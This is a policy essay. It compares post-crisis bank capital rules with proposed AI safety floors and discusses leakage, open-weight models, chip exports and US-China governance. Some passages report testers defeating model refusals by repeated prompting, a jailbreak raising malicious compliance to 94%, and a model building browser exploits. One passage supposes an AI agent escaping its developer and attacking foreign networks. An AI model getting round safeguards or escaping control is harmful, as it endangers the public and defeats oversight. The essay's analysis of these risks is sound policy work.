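Regulators around the world agreed on the last parts of Basel III in 2017, but the United States has still not put them into effect. In 2023, under President Biden, US regulators proposed raising the largest banks' capital requirements by 19% (Roland, 2026, *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*). Banks fought the plan, and it failed.

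The replacement came out on 19 March 2026 and would lower requirements. Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) records the staff's estimates:

| Banks | Effect of the March proposals | Effect with planned changes to stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | −2.4% | −4.8% |
| Other large | −3.0% | −5.2% |
| Smaller | −7.8% | No estimate given |

Stress tests estimate how much capital large banks would lose in a severe recession. The percentages are cuts to the requirement, so a 4.8% cut would lower an $8 requirement to about $7.62. The staff expected these cuts and an earlier change to another capital rule to lower requirements across the banking system by a total of $117 billion. Banks hold more than $2 trillion of capital. The staff thought the lower requirements would make bank failures more likely, but only by an immaterial amount.

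The Federal Reserve finalised changes to its stress tests on 30 September. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected the Basel rules to be final by the end of the year, according to Portfolio.

Leakage was one of the officials' reasons for relaxing the rules. Bowman said that many post-crisis requirements had pushed activity into the less regulated nonbank sector. Another Fed governor, Christopher Waller, said that mortgage activity had largely moved to nonbanks and that he doubted anyone had intended this. The March proposals would reduce the capital that banks need to make and service mortgages.

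Lowering the capital requirement may bring some mortgages back to banks, but it cannot reverse the part of the shift that came from better technology. Regulators could also try to reduce leakage by imposing more duties on nonbanks. That might preserve more of the floor's protection, but bank regulators may lack the legal authority to do it. The same choice would arise if AI developers began moving work outside a safety floor, and companies inside it would have an obvious interest in lowering the floor because that would cost them less.

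Lobbying has stopped a large increase in bank capital requirements and probably secured a small cut, but it has not undone the main reform. The Federal Reserve says that regulators substantially increased banks' capital after the 2007–09 crisis, and that it will remain substantially higher than before the crisis under the March proposals. Staff also expected requirements to be at least as strict as before the pandemic. This record is more hopeful than New York's weakening of the RAISE Act. One important difference is that it took a global financial crisis to produce the stricter bank rules.

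### Details that an AI regulator could copy

Some of the proposed changes address weaknesses that AI floors share. The largest banks must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, which depends partly on their size and their links to other banks. The Fed now bases several of the surcharge's measurements on year-end figures, so a bank can lower its surcharge by shrinking its risky business in December and expanding it again in January. The March proposal would use daily or monthly averages instead. Similarly, if an auditor checked how an AI developer divided its computing power on one announced day, the developer could change the division just for that day. Continuous records would reduce that opportunity.

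The surcharge currently rises in steps of 0.5 percentage points. The proposal would reduce the steps to 0.1 points, so that a small change in a bank's activities no longer causes a large change in its capital. AI laws with one or two revenue tiers have the same problem, and a gradual scale would give a growing developer less reason to stay just below a threshold. Such a scale would suit duties like the amount of safety research better than a licence, which a developer either needs or does not.

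The Fed would also adjust the surcharge automatically for economic growth and inflation. Waller pointed out that in 1930 the largest bank in the world had $6 billion in assets, about the size of a community bank today. An automatic formula helps when regulators know why a threshold goes out of date and whether it should rise or fall. The trend in the computing power needed to train a dangerous model is harder to measure, so a regulator would still have to review a formula based on it.

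Large banks have to hold extra capital because one bank's failure could damage the whole financial system. By the same reasoning, a merged AI project might need stricter safety rules than any of the companies it replaced. Merging developers would end the competition between them but would also concentrate the consequences of a mistake.

### Where the comparison fails

Capital is much easier to measure than careful alignment work, because accountants had standard ways to value a loan long before 1988. Banks still exploited the difference between a credit guarantee and a liquidity guarantee for years. A safety floor for AI would probably contain more loopholes of this kind, because its basic terms are less settled.

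An AI regulator would have about five American frontier developers to watch instead of thousands of banks, so it might quickly notice if one moved its research to an affiliate. But one developer escaping the rules would matter more than a small bank operating outside the capital rules, which barely affects other banks.

Banks that obey the rules also get privileges in return, such as taking insured deposits and borrowing from the central bank in an emergency. They would lose these by becoming shadow banks, which probably helps explain why so much lending stayed with them. The main AI floors that American legislators have proposed offer developers few comparable privileges. A government could add some, for example by buying AI services only from licensed developers. That would make leaving the regulated system less attractive, but it might not persuade a developer to stay if it expected to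 win the whole market by racing.

The most important difference between banking and AI is that authorities may be unable to contain an AI failure. When a bank fails, they can protect its depositors, sell its loans and lend to other banks before the panic spreads. These measures were expensive and incomplete in the crisis of 2007–09, but economies did recover, which would not be possible after the worst AI disasters.

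To see the effect of partial leakage, suppose each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a floor would reduce a covered developer's chance to 1%.

| Arrangement | Combined chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No floor | 27.1% |
| Floor covers all three | 3.0% |
| Floor covers two, and the third's risk stays the same | 11.8% |
| Floor covers two, and the third's risk rises to 15% | 16.7% |

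A floor that covers two of the three developers achieves 63% of the possible reduction in risk if the third doesn't change its behavior, and 43% if the third becomes more dangerous by taking over work that the others give up. Even the lower figure might count as moderate success by the standards of the British study, but for AI it would leave a one-in-six chance of an irreversible disaster.

The British leakage rate of one-third therefore can't be used to predict the rate for AI or to judge how much leakage would be tolerable. The mortgage evidence is more useful because it shows that shadow banks took over the loans they could fund without deposits and left banks with many of the rest. The equivalent question for a frontier AI floor is whether developers outside it can obtain enough computing power, skilled staff and knowledge of the leading models to do the same work as those inside.

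## Developers a national floor does not reach

AI work can escape a national safety floor in four ways, which differ in who can use them and how a government could respond.

| Way out | Who could use it | How quickly | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying below a revenue or compute threshold | Small developers, and larger ones that train efficiently | At once | Duties that depend on what a model can do |
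| Publishing open weights | Developers that can do without selling access, and anyone who downloads the model | On the day of release, permanently | Tests before release; duties on companies that host the model |
| Training or renting computing power abroad | Any developer with money and a willing data centre | Probably months | Rules that follow the company; duties on chip sellers and cloud providers |
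| Plain non-compliance | Any developer, especially one with few assets the government can seize | At once | Inspections, whistleblowers and heavy penalties |

A foreign developer with no business in the country doesn't need a way out, because the floor never covered it.

### Below the threshold

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. That is 58% of the EU's threshold and about 6% of California's. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 86 times as many operations by an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative, yet the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

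A compute threshold is more likely to exempt a developer behind the frontier than one at it. The newest models still tend to need very large training runs, but a developer content to be some months behind may never reach the threshold. If it gives its models away, it may also earn too little to reach a revenue threshold.

Governments can still test models from developers their rules don't reach, and they don't need the developer's help if the model is open-weight. The Commerce Department's CAISI has tested Chinese models this way, and judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. But without the developer's help, officials can test a model only after its weights are public, when anyone else can download them too.

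### After the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies, monitor users or ban them. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused requests from the institute's testers, who got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

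Such a model can do damage without being the best in the world. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

The size of the largest models limits who can run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for it uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most users therefore depend on a hosting company, which a government can regulate. This dependence may be temporary, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

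An American floor could require tests before an American company publishes a model's weights. But the strongest open models are Chinese, so the rule would not cover the models that most need it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open models (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### Adding a third developer to the game

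Suppose a floor requires A and B, from the two-developer game, to be Careful but does not cover a third developer, C, which always goes Fast. C can compete for only a share *c* of A and B's customers, because the rest insist on the newest models.

For the share *c* of customers that C can win, A and B are careful while their rival is fast, so each gets a payoff of −8. For the other customers, each gets 35, as when both are careful and there is no C. Each therefore receives 35(1 − *c*) − 8*c*, or 35 − 43*c*. Going Fast would bring 20 instead of −8 for the customers C can win, so the penalty for caution is 28*c*.

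Now assume that C can compete for every customer when its model is as good as theirs, and that *c* halves for every four months C is behind.

| C's lag | Share of customers C can win | Penalty for caution | Payoff to A and B under the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 28 | −8 |
| 4 months | 50% | 14 | 13.5 |
| 6 months | 35% | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| 8 months | 25% | 7 | 24.3 |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 3.5 | 29.6 |
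| 24 months | 1.6% | 0.4 | 34.3 |

Assume A and B would still get 20 each if there were no floor and all three developers went Fast. They then do better under the floor as long as C, the developer outside it, is more than about six months behind. If C is two years behind, its presence lowers their payoffs by less than one unit. If C is less than about six months behind, A and B would gain from repeal, although the public might still want two of the three developers to be careful.

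The break-even point depends heavily on how quickly customers lose interest in an older model. If *c* halves every two months, C can get within three months of A and B before they prefer to race. The evidence on customers is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight in August 2026. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Price matters as well as quality, and the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader.

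A floor also loses political support when a developer outside its reach comes close to catching up with the developers it covers. After Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not afford to slow AI with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Legislators could include a clause that relaxes the floor if an outside developer comes too close. The AI Futures Project suggests something similar for its risk cap. Such a clause would need a reliable measure of the gap between outside developers and those the floor covers.

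### How far behind the outsiders are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took that day's leading open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method counts a near tie as catching up, and the lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher.

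Open models may be further behind the frontier than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Leading companies also don't release all their best models. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

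AISI's comparison is narrower because it covers only hacking. It used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October using its own cyber index.

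The lag also changes with every release. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed model when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These estimates fall on both sides of the example's six-month break-even point. A law that relaxed at six months could be in force by one measure and suspended by another, and companies that wanted it suspended would favour the second measure.

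### Distillation and the leaders' pace

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer benefits from work that another developer paid for, but it can't copy an ability that the stronger model doesn't have yet.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese developers in September, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities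 extracted from American models.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and the US government has its own reasons to play down Chinese progress. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* provides better evidence. It describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had become mainstream in Chinese industry. According to the article, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* attributes some of that model's strength to distillation, but many of the gains to its unusual size of 2.8 trillion parameters.

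If followers copy leaders, a floor that slows the leaders will slow the followers too. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. This implies that without new American work to copy, Chinese developers would advance at one-third to two-thirds of their present speed.

Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and half of the followers' progress comes from copying them. If a floor halves the leaders' pace, the copied half of the followers' progress also halves, so the followers slow to three-quarters of their old pace. They then catch up after two years, instead of the one year it would take if they copied nothing. The six-month lead and the extra year are both rough judgements, but the direction of the effect is plausible, and it makes the drawback of a national floor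 smaller than the size of the gap alone suggests.

Slower development might even preserve more of the lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so a rushed breakthrough might be stolen almost immediately. Extra time would help only if the companies spent some of it on security.

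A floor could also make copying harder by requiring developers to verify their customers' identities. At present, strict developers lose sales to lax ones. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as American export law allowed. A common duty would remove the reward for selling to doubtful customers, though fraudulent accounts would remain a problem.

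### Conditions on market access

A government can require every model sold in its territory to meet the floor, wherever the developer trained it. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* proposes that developers keep auditable records of how they train, test and monitor their models, and that countries make those records a condition of market access.

In the three-developer example, suppose C is four months behind and half the customers it could win are in the country that closes its market. C can then compete for 25% of the customers instead of 50%, and the payoff to A and B rises from 13.5 to 24.3. A and B prefer the floor again, even though C is still four months behind. C also has a reason to meet the floor if it wants those customers back.

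Closing the market does not reduce the harm C's model could do from abroad. It is also hard to enforce against open weights, which a company can download and run privately. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Regulating the hosting companies would reach most users of the largest models, but it would take away a cheaper product.

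*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the US government had chosen narrower measures: technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

### Renting chips abroad

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but for several years the companies could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

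On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released an interim rule restricting remote access to advanced computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one. An operator that already has the chips also needs permission before it starts selling these companies that much access. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership.

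The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier data centre. But if each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that, 750 chips could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months.

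The rule may also face a legal challenge. The department used to advise that export controls did not cover sales of computing power, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the department had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

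This is a restriction on China rather than a safety floor. It applies to Chinese companies however careful they are, and does not stop an American developer from training a model in Malaysia. A floor can cover that developer by applying to the whole company instead of to data centres in the United States. The floor could then require cloud providers to confirm that any customer planning a very large training run holds a licence, using much the same customer checks.

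Enforcement can take longer than developers outside a national floor need to catch up. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, for suspected chip smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and Commerce did not add the company to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Most estimates of how far open models lag are shorter than the time this case took.

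### Have developers moved to escape AI rules?

It is hard to find good evidence that any frontier developer has relocated because of an AI safety rule. The United Nations University article warns that developers might move to places with fewer restrictions but names none that has. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2023 report that OpenAI might leave the EU if it found the rules too strict. Three years later, OpenAI was publishing documents to show how it complied with the rules.

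Abiri argues that investment tends to go to regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He also cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That finding is only loosely relevant to AI, because a developer can rent a foreign data centre far more easily than a manufacturer can move a factory.

The lack of known cases of developers relocating to avoid frontier AI laws is weak evidence that stricter laws would not drive them away. The existing laws are recent and mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, which gives them little reason to move. A licence that delayed every model by a year would give them much more reason.

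The growth of rented computing in Southeast Asia is better evidence of what developers can move abroad. Within a few years, Chinese developers shifted some of their work to foreign data centres while the companies stayed in China. But chip controls denied them the hardware at home, which is a stronger reason to move work abroad than the cost of an audit.

An American developer that moved its headquarters abroad to avoid a safety licence would also lose some of its access to chips. The November rule requires export licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies based in the United States that meet its reporting requirements, so a developer that left could need a licence.

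## Racing between countries

A national safety floor puts American developers on equal terms with one another but may put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. If the law requires three months of testing before release, a Chinese developer that skips the tests gains up to three months on them.

A purely American merger has the same gap, so a fair comparison sets a floor against a project that covers the same countries:

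| | Only the United States takes part | The United States and China take part |
|---|---|---|
| Developers stay separate | National floor | International floor |
| Developers merge | National project | Joint project |
| Who can still race | Chinese developers | Countries that stay out, and members that cheat |

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years, potentially decades. In Li Gan's model of three racing developers, a speed rule limited to 12 months of delay achieved less than half of the possible reduction in risk. If both estimates are roughly right, the rest depends on foreign developers slowing down too.

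### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies should try to secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China. The main danger it describes is what the Chinese government would do with the most capable AI. Repression has always needed many people to carry out surveillance and enforce orders, but powerful AI might do much of that work.

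Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety. If Chinese developers are only weeks or months behind, it says, American companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. The earlier example with a third developer outside the floor supports this. When the outsider was 12 to 24 months behind, the two regulated developers kept 85% to 98% of what they would have had with no outsider.

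The paper's evidence on Chinese safety practices is worrying but limited. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are better evidence about misuse than about whether Chinese developers would lose control of their systems, and developers may run tests they don't publish.

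A lead reduces the risk from racing only if somebody uses it to slow down. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, every frontier developer is American, and they are still releasing models with large jumps in ability. Without a safety floor, they would have the same reasons to race one another as they do now.

Anthropic supports safety talks with China and expects them to go best when the American lead is large. That is plausible if China has more to gain from cooperation when it is behind. But an agreement that slowed both countries equally would preserve the gap between them, so a government two years behind might see inspections as a way to keep it from catching up.

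### How much delay a lead can buy

The AI Futures Project would start using the lead now, partly because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal.

Suppose again that half of China's progress comes from copying American work. If American developers stop completely, Chinese developers continue at half speed and close one month of the gap every two months. Each month of lead therefore allows two months of delay in total, whether the Americans stop or only slow down. A six-month lead allows one year of delay, and the lead that Anthropic wants would allow two to four years. Four years is close to the 51 months of delay under the best speed rule in Gan's model.

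So a large enough lead could achieve much of what an international agreement would, but only if the United States was willing to use up the whole lead and Chinese developers didn't cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Preventing the copying would help further, because Chinese developers would then advance at half speed whatever the Americans did, and American developers could work at half speed indefinitely without losing any of their lead.

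The AI Futures Project gives other reasons for the United States to begin alone. China might adopt similar limits because it also wants AI development to be safe, and the United States would gain experience it could use in a later agreement. The United States could also speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Having that option makes a national floor less risky for the country, but it also means developers can rely on the floor less.

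The two positions are largely compatible, since a longer lead allows a longer delay. They differ mainly over timing. Anthropic's paper treats a secure lead as the precondition for productive talks, while the AI Futures Project would move from domestic limits to international ones as early as possible.

### Four ways to govern a race between states

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that national standards are a promising way to govern how people use AI but "less viable" where states are racing to develop it. They think only four international arrangements could work for governing states' military sectors.

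| Arrangement | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | States stop the technology from spreading and agree on how to use it | It may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons |
| Intrusive monitoring | States or an international body supervise AI development everywhere | Major powers have no clear record of accepting such limits |
| International monopoly | One organisation controls the most advanced AI | Countries give up some sovereignty |
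| Hegemony | One actor gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it | The winner may not show restraint |

An international safety floor on development would need the monitoring in the second row, and a joint project belongs in the third row. Anthropic's plan for a 12-to-24-month lead is much milder than hegemony, but both rely on the hope that whoever is ahead will behave well.

Non-proliferation has the strongest precedent in the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. But a similar treaty for AI would mainly restrain countries that don't yet have frontier developers. The United States and China could keep racing each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after they signed the nuclear treaty.

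The historical record is less encouraging for a floor that binds the two leading countries. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nuclear inspectors have worked mostly in regional powers, and great powers have not accepted equally invasive checks. AI for hacking would be especially hard to inspect because a cyberweapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it, whereas inspectors can count missiles without making them less useful.

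An agreement may still be possible without a precedent, because there have been few technologies of this kind. But the lack of one suggests that a plan should not depend on China or the United States accepting inspections just because smaller countries have. Emery‑Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which of non-proliferation, verification or a monopoly is most feasible.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

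*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that national regulators inspect AI companies and that an international body check the regulators. This body, the International AI Organization, would certify jurisdictions whose oversight of AI met an agreed minimum standard. International bodies already do something similar in aviation and anti-money laundering, where they assess whether governments supervise airlines and banks properly.

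Countries would first agree on minimum standards. To be certified, each would write the standards into its own law and appoint a regulator, and the organisation would examine whether the law met the standards and whether the regulator enforced it. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified places, and they could also refuse to export specialised chips to those places. The organisation could make both trade rules a condition of certification, so that uncertified places could not avoid the restrictions by trading through a member.

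We can see how much pressure this would take by treating the two developers in the earlier game as countries. A country that goes Fast while the other is Careful gains 27, so losing trade worth more than 27 would make certification the better choice. If losing access to advanced chips also slowed its developers enough to halve the gain, losing trade worth more than 13.5 would be enough. Chip controls therefore help both by penalizing a country that refuses certification and by reducing its gain from refusing.

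The pressure would probably work best on countries that host data centres but have no frontier developers. Several of them already need American permission to buy chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule on remote access also requires licences for advanced chips sent to the United Arab Emirates, except those for preapproved organisations. The rule also restricts chip factories from handing over advanced chips made for designers that lack American approval. A certification scheme could use the same controls, but would have to base them on safety instead of nationality. The rule also removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced models, so an uncertified country that couldn't get the chips to train a model might still get a trained one.

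China would be harder to pressure because it has a huge domestic market and its own chip industry. Its government might also want its developers to race, in which case an AI organisation would have to ask a government to enforce a rule that the government itself hoped to break. Aviation regulators rarely face this problem, since no government gains when its airlines skip maintenance. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so the floor would not apply to any country's military programmes.

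The United States might not pass yet either, because it has no federal floor. The organisation would have to decide whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois were enough. A binding national floor is therefore a likely first step towards an international one.

### Inspecting another country's computing power

Auditors and whistleblowers could enforce a limit on computing power inside one country, but only if the government will punish companies for lying. A government that wants to cheat can order its developers to lie, silence whistleblowers and tamper with the equipment.

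The AI Futures Project wants hardware that can withstand a determined state's efforts to defeat it. One example is the network tap, a device that records data passing between computers. Taps might reveal a large training run, because training usually moves far more data between chips than answering customers' queries does. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect this way, because much of it consists of running the model, as answering queries does, and scoring its output.

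Inspectors also have to find undeclared data centres, and a smaller hidden site can undermine a stricter agreement. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and has agreed to use only 5% of them for capability research. A secret site with 50,000 chips would double that research. If half the country's chips were already used for such research, the same site would add only 10%.

Catching a cheat quickly also matters more under a strict agreement. If two countries agree to work at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed, it is three months ahead after six months. If they had agreed to stop, it would be six months ahead.

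The AI Futures Project warns that if countries don't prepare to verify an agreement, each might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips, because neither side could tell what the other's chips were doing. With preparation, they could modify data centres to run models but not train them. Companies could then keep serving customers, which should make an agreement easier to accept.

An agreement that limits research but not the construction of data centres could also make its own collapse more dangerous. If countries raised the share of their computing power used for capability research from 5% back to 50%, that research would expand tenfold even if they had built no new data centres in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has proposed deterring this with "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. The threat might stabilise the agreement, but would also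 make a false accusation of cheating much more serious.

### What a joint project adds

Members of a joint project could observe its work directly. A Chinese scientist working on its training runs would not have to rely on an inspector's report about them, and her government could help decide whether to continue them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues also expect a monopoly to need less invasive monitoring. If all frontier development happened in one organisation, inspectors elsewhere would only have to establish that nobody was doing comparable work. Under an international floor, they would also have to judge whether each permitted training run met the standard.

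The project would still depend on its members not running secret programmes, and it might make such programmes easier. A member could send staff to learn the project's methods and then use them at a hidden site. Under a safety floor, that country would have to discover the same knowledge itself or steal it from a foreign developer. The project could protect its methods by giving staff access to only part of the work, but each country would then see less of the work it had joined to observe.

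| | International floor | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must establish | No hidden development, and careful work at every permitted developer | No frontier development outside the project |
| What a country gives up | Some secrecy | Control of its frontier developers |
| What a secret programme can build on | The country's own research | The research of every member |
| What happens if a member leaves | It still has its own developers and can race at once | It must rebuild, unless it seizes project data centres on its soil |

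The last row favours a joint project if members might leave on impulse, because a member that left would need time to rebuild. It favours a floor if the host is the member most likely to leave, because the host might take the joint project's most capable models with it. MacAskill's plan to divide the model weights among the founders is meant to prevent this.

Belfield's and MacAskill's designs for a joint project would not include China at first, so they would not end the race with China by themselves. Such a project would still need an agreement with China on limits for Chinese developers, which would effectively be an international safety floor. MAGIC, the world laboratory, would be open to China from the start, but every member would have to give up far more.

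An international floor therefore looks easier to start than a joint project between the two countries, but the joint project looks easier to inspect once it exists. Inspectors of a joint project wouldn't have to judge whether alignment work is careful, so the case for it is stronger for anyone who thinks they can't.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have announced no limits on development. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold talks, which the White House said would begin by November.

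According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the talks to cover exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for the countries to warn each other of serious incidents. Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further at their meeting in Shenzhen that month.

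The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what they would contain or when the countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

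These steps are useful even though neither country can yet inspect the other. Shared testing methods could become the common standard that certification requires. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese networks, a warning through the direct channel might keep Beijing from treating the accident as an attack. But a country can take part in both and keep racing, because neither slows it down.

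Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out an international body that judged American law. He and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's remarks fit that reading, since he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

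### Chip exports and the December defence bill

Advanced chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for safety commitments. According to a forecast cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

American policy on selling these chips has changed repeatedly. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is a generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Bessent says Chinese companies ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply. An offer that the US government may withdraw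 within a year is worth less to a buyer planning data centres, and would also be worth less in a safety negotiation.

Congress is now close to taking some of these decisions away from the president. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed:

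- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or another way to detect diversion.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, after a period of negotiation with allies.

The tracking requirement would help most with verification, because inspectors could use it to look for undeclared data centres. It would not reveal Chinese-made chips or chips that smugglers had already moved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded in testimony on 1 December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

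The other two bills would probably lengthen the American lead, which would reduce the disadvantage of a national floor. Huang mainly objects that a ban would give Huawei a protected home market where it could grow and improve its chips. Anthropic replies that China has spent heavily on its chip industry since before the controls began and still can't match American and allied suppliers. If Huang is right in the long run, the controls will give the most leverage in the next few years.

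None of the three bills, as reported, offers China chips in return for accepting a safety standard. A ban gives leverage for certification only if good conduct can lift it. Reports differ on how long the AI Overwatch Act's ban would last. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a version that would make it permanent. Negotiators could offer to let a temporary ban lapse, but they would have to persuade Congress to change the law before they could lift a permanent one.
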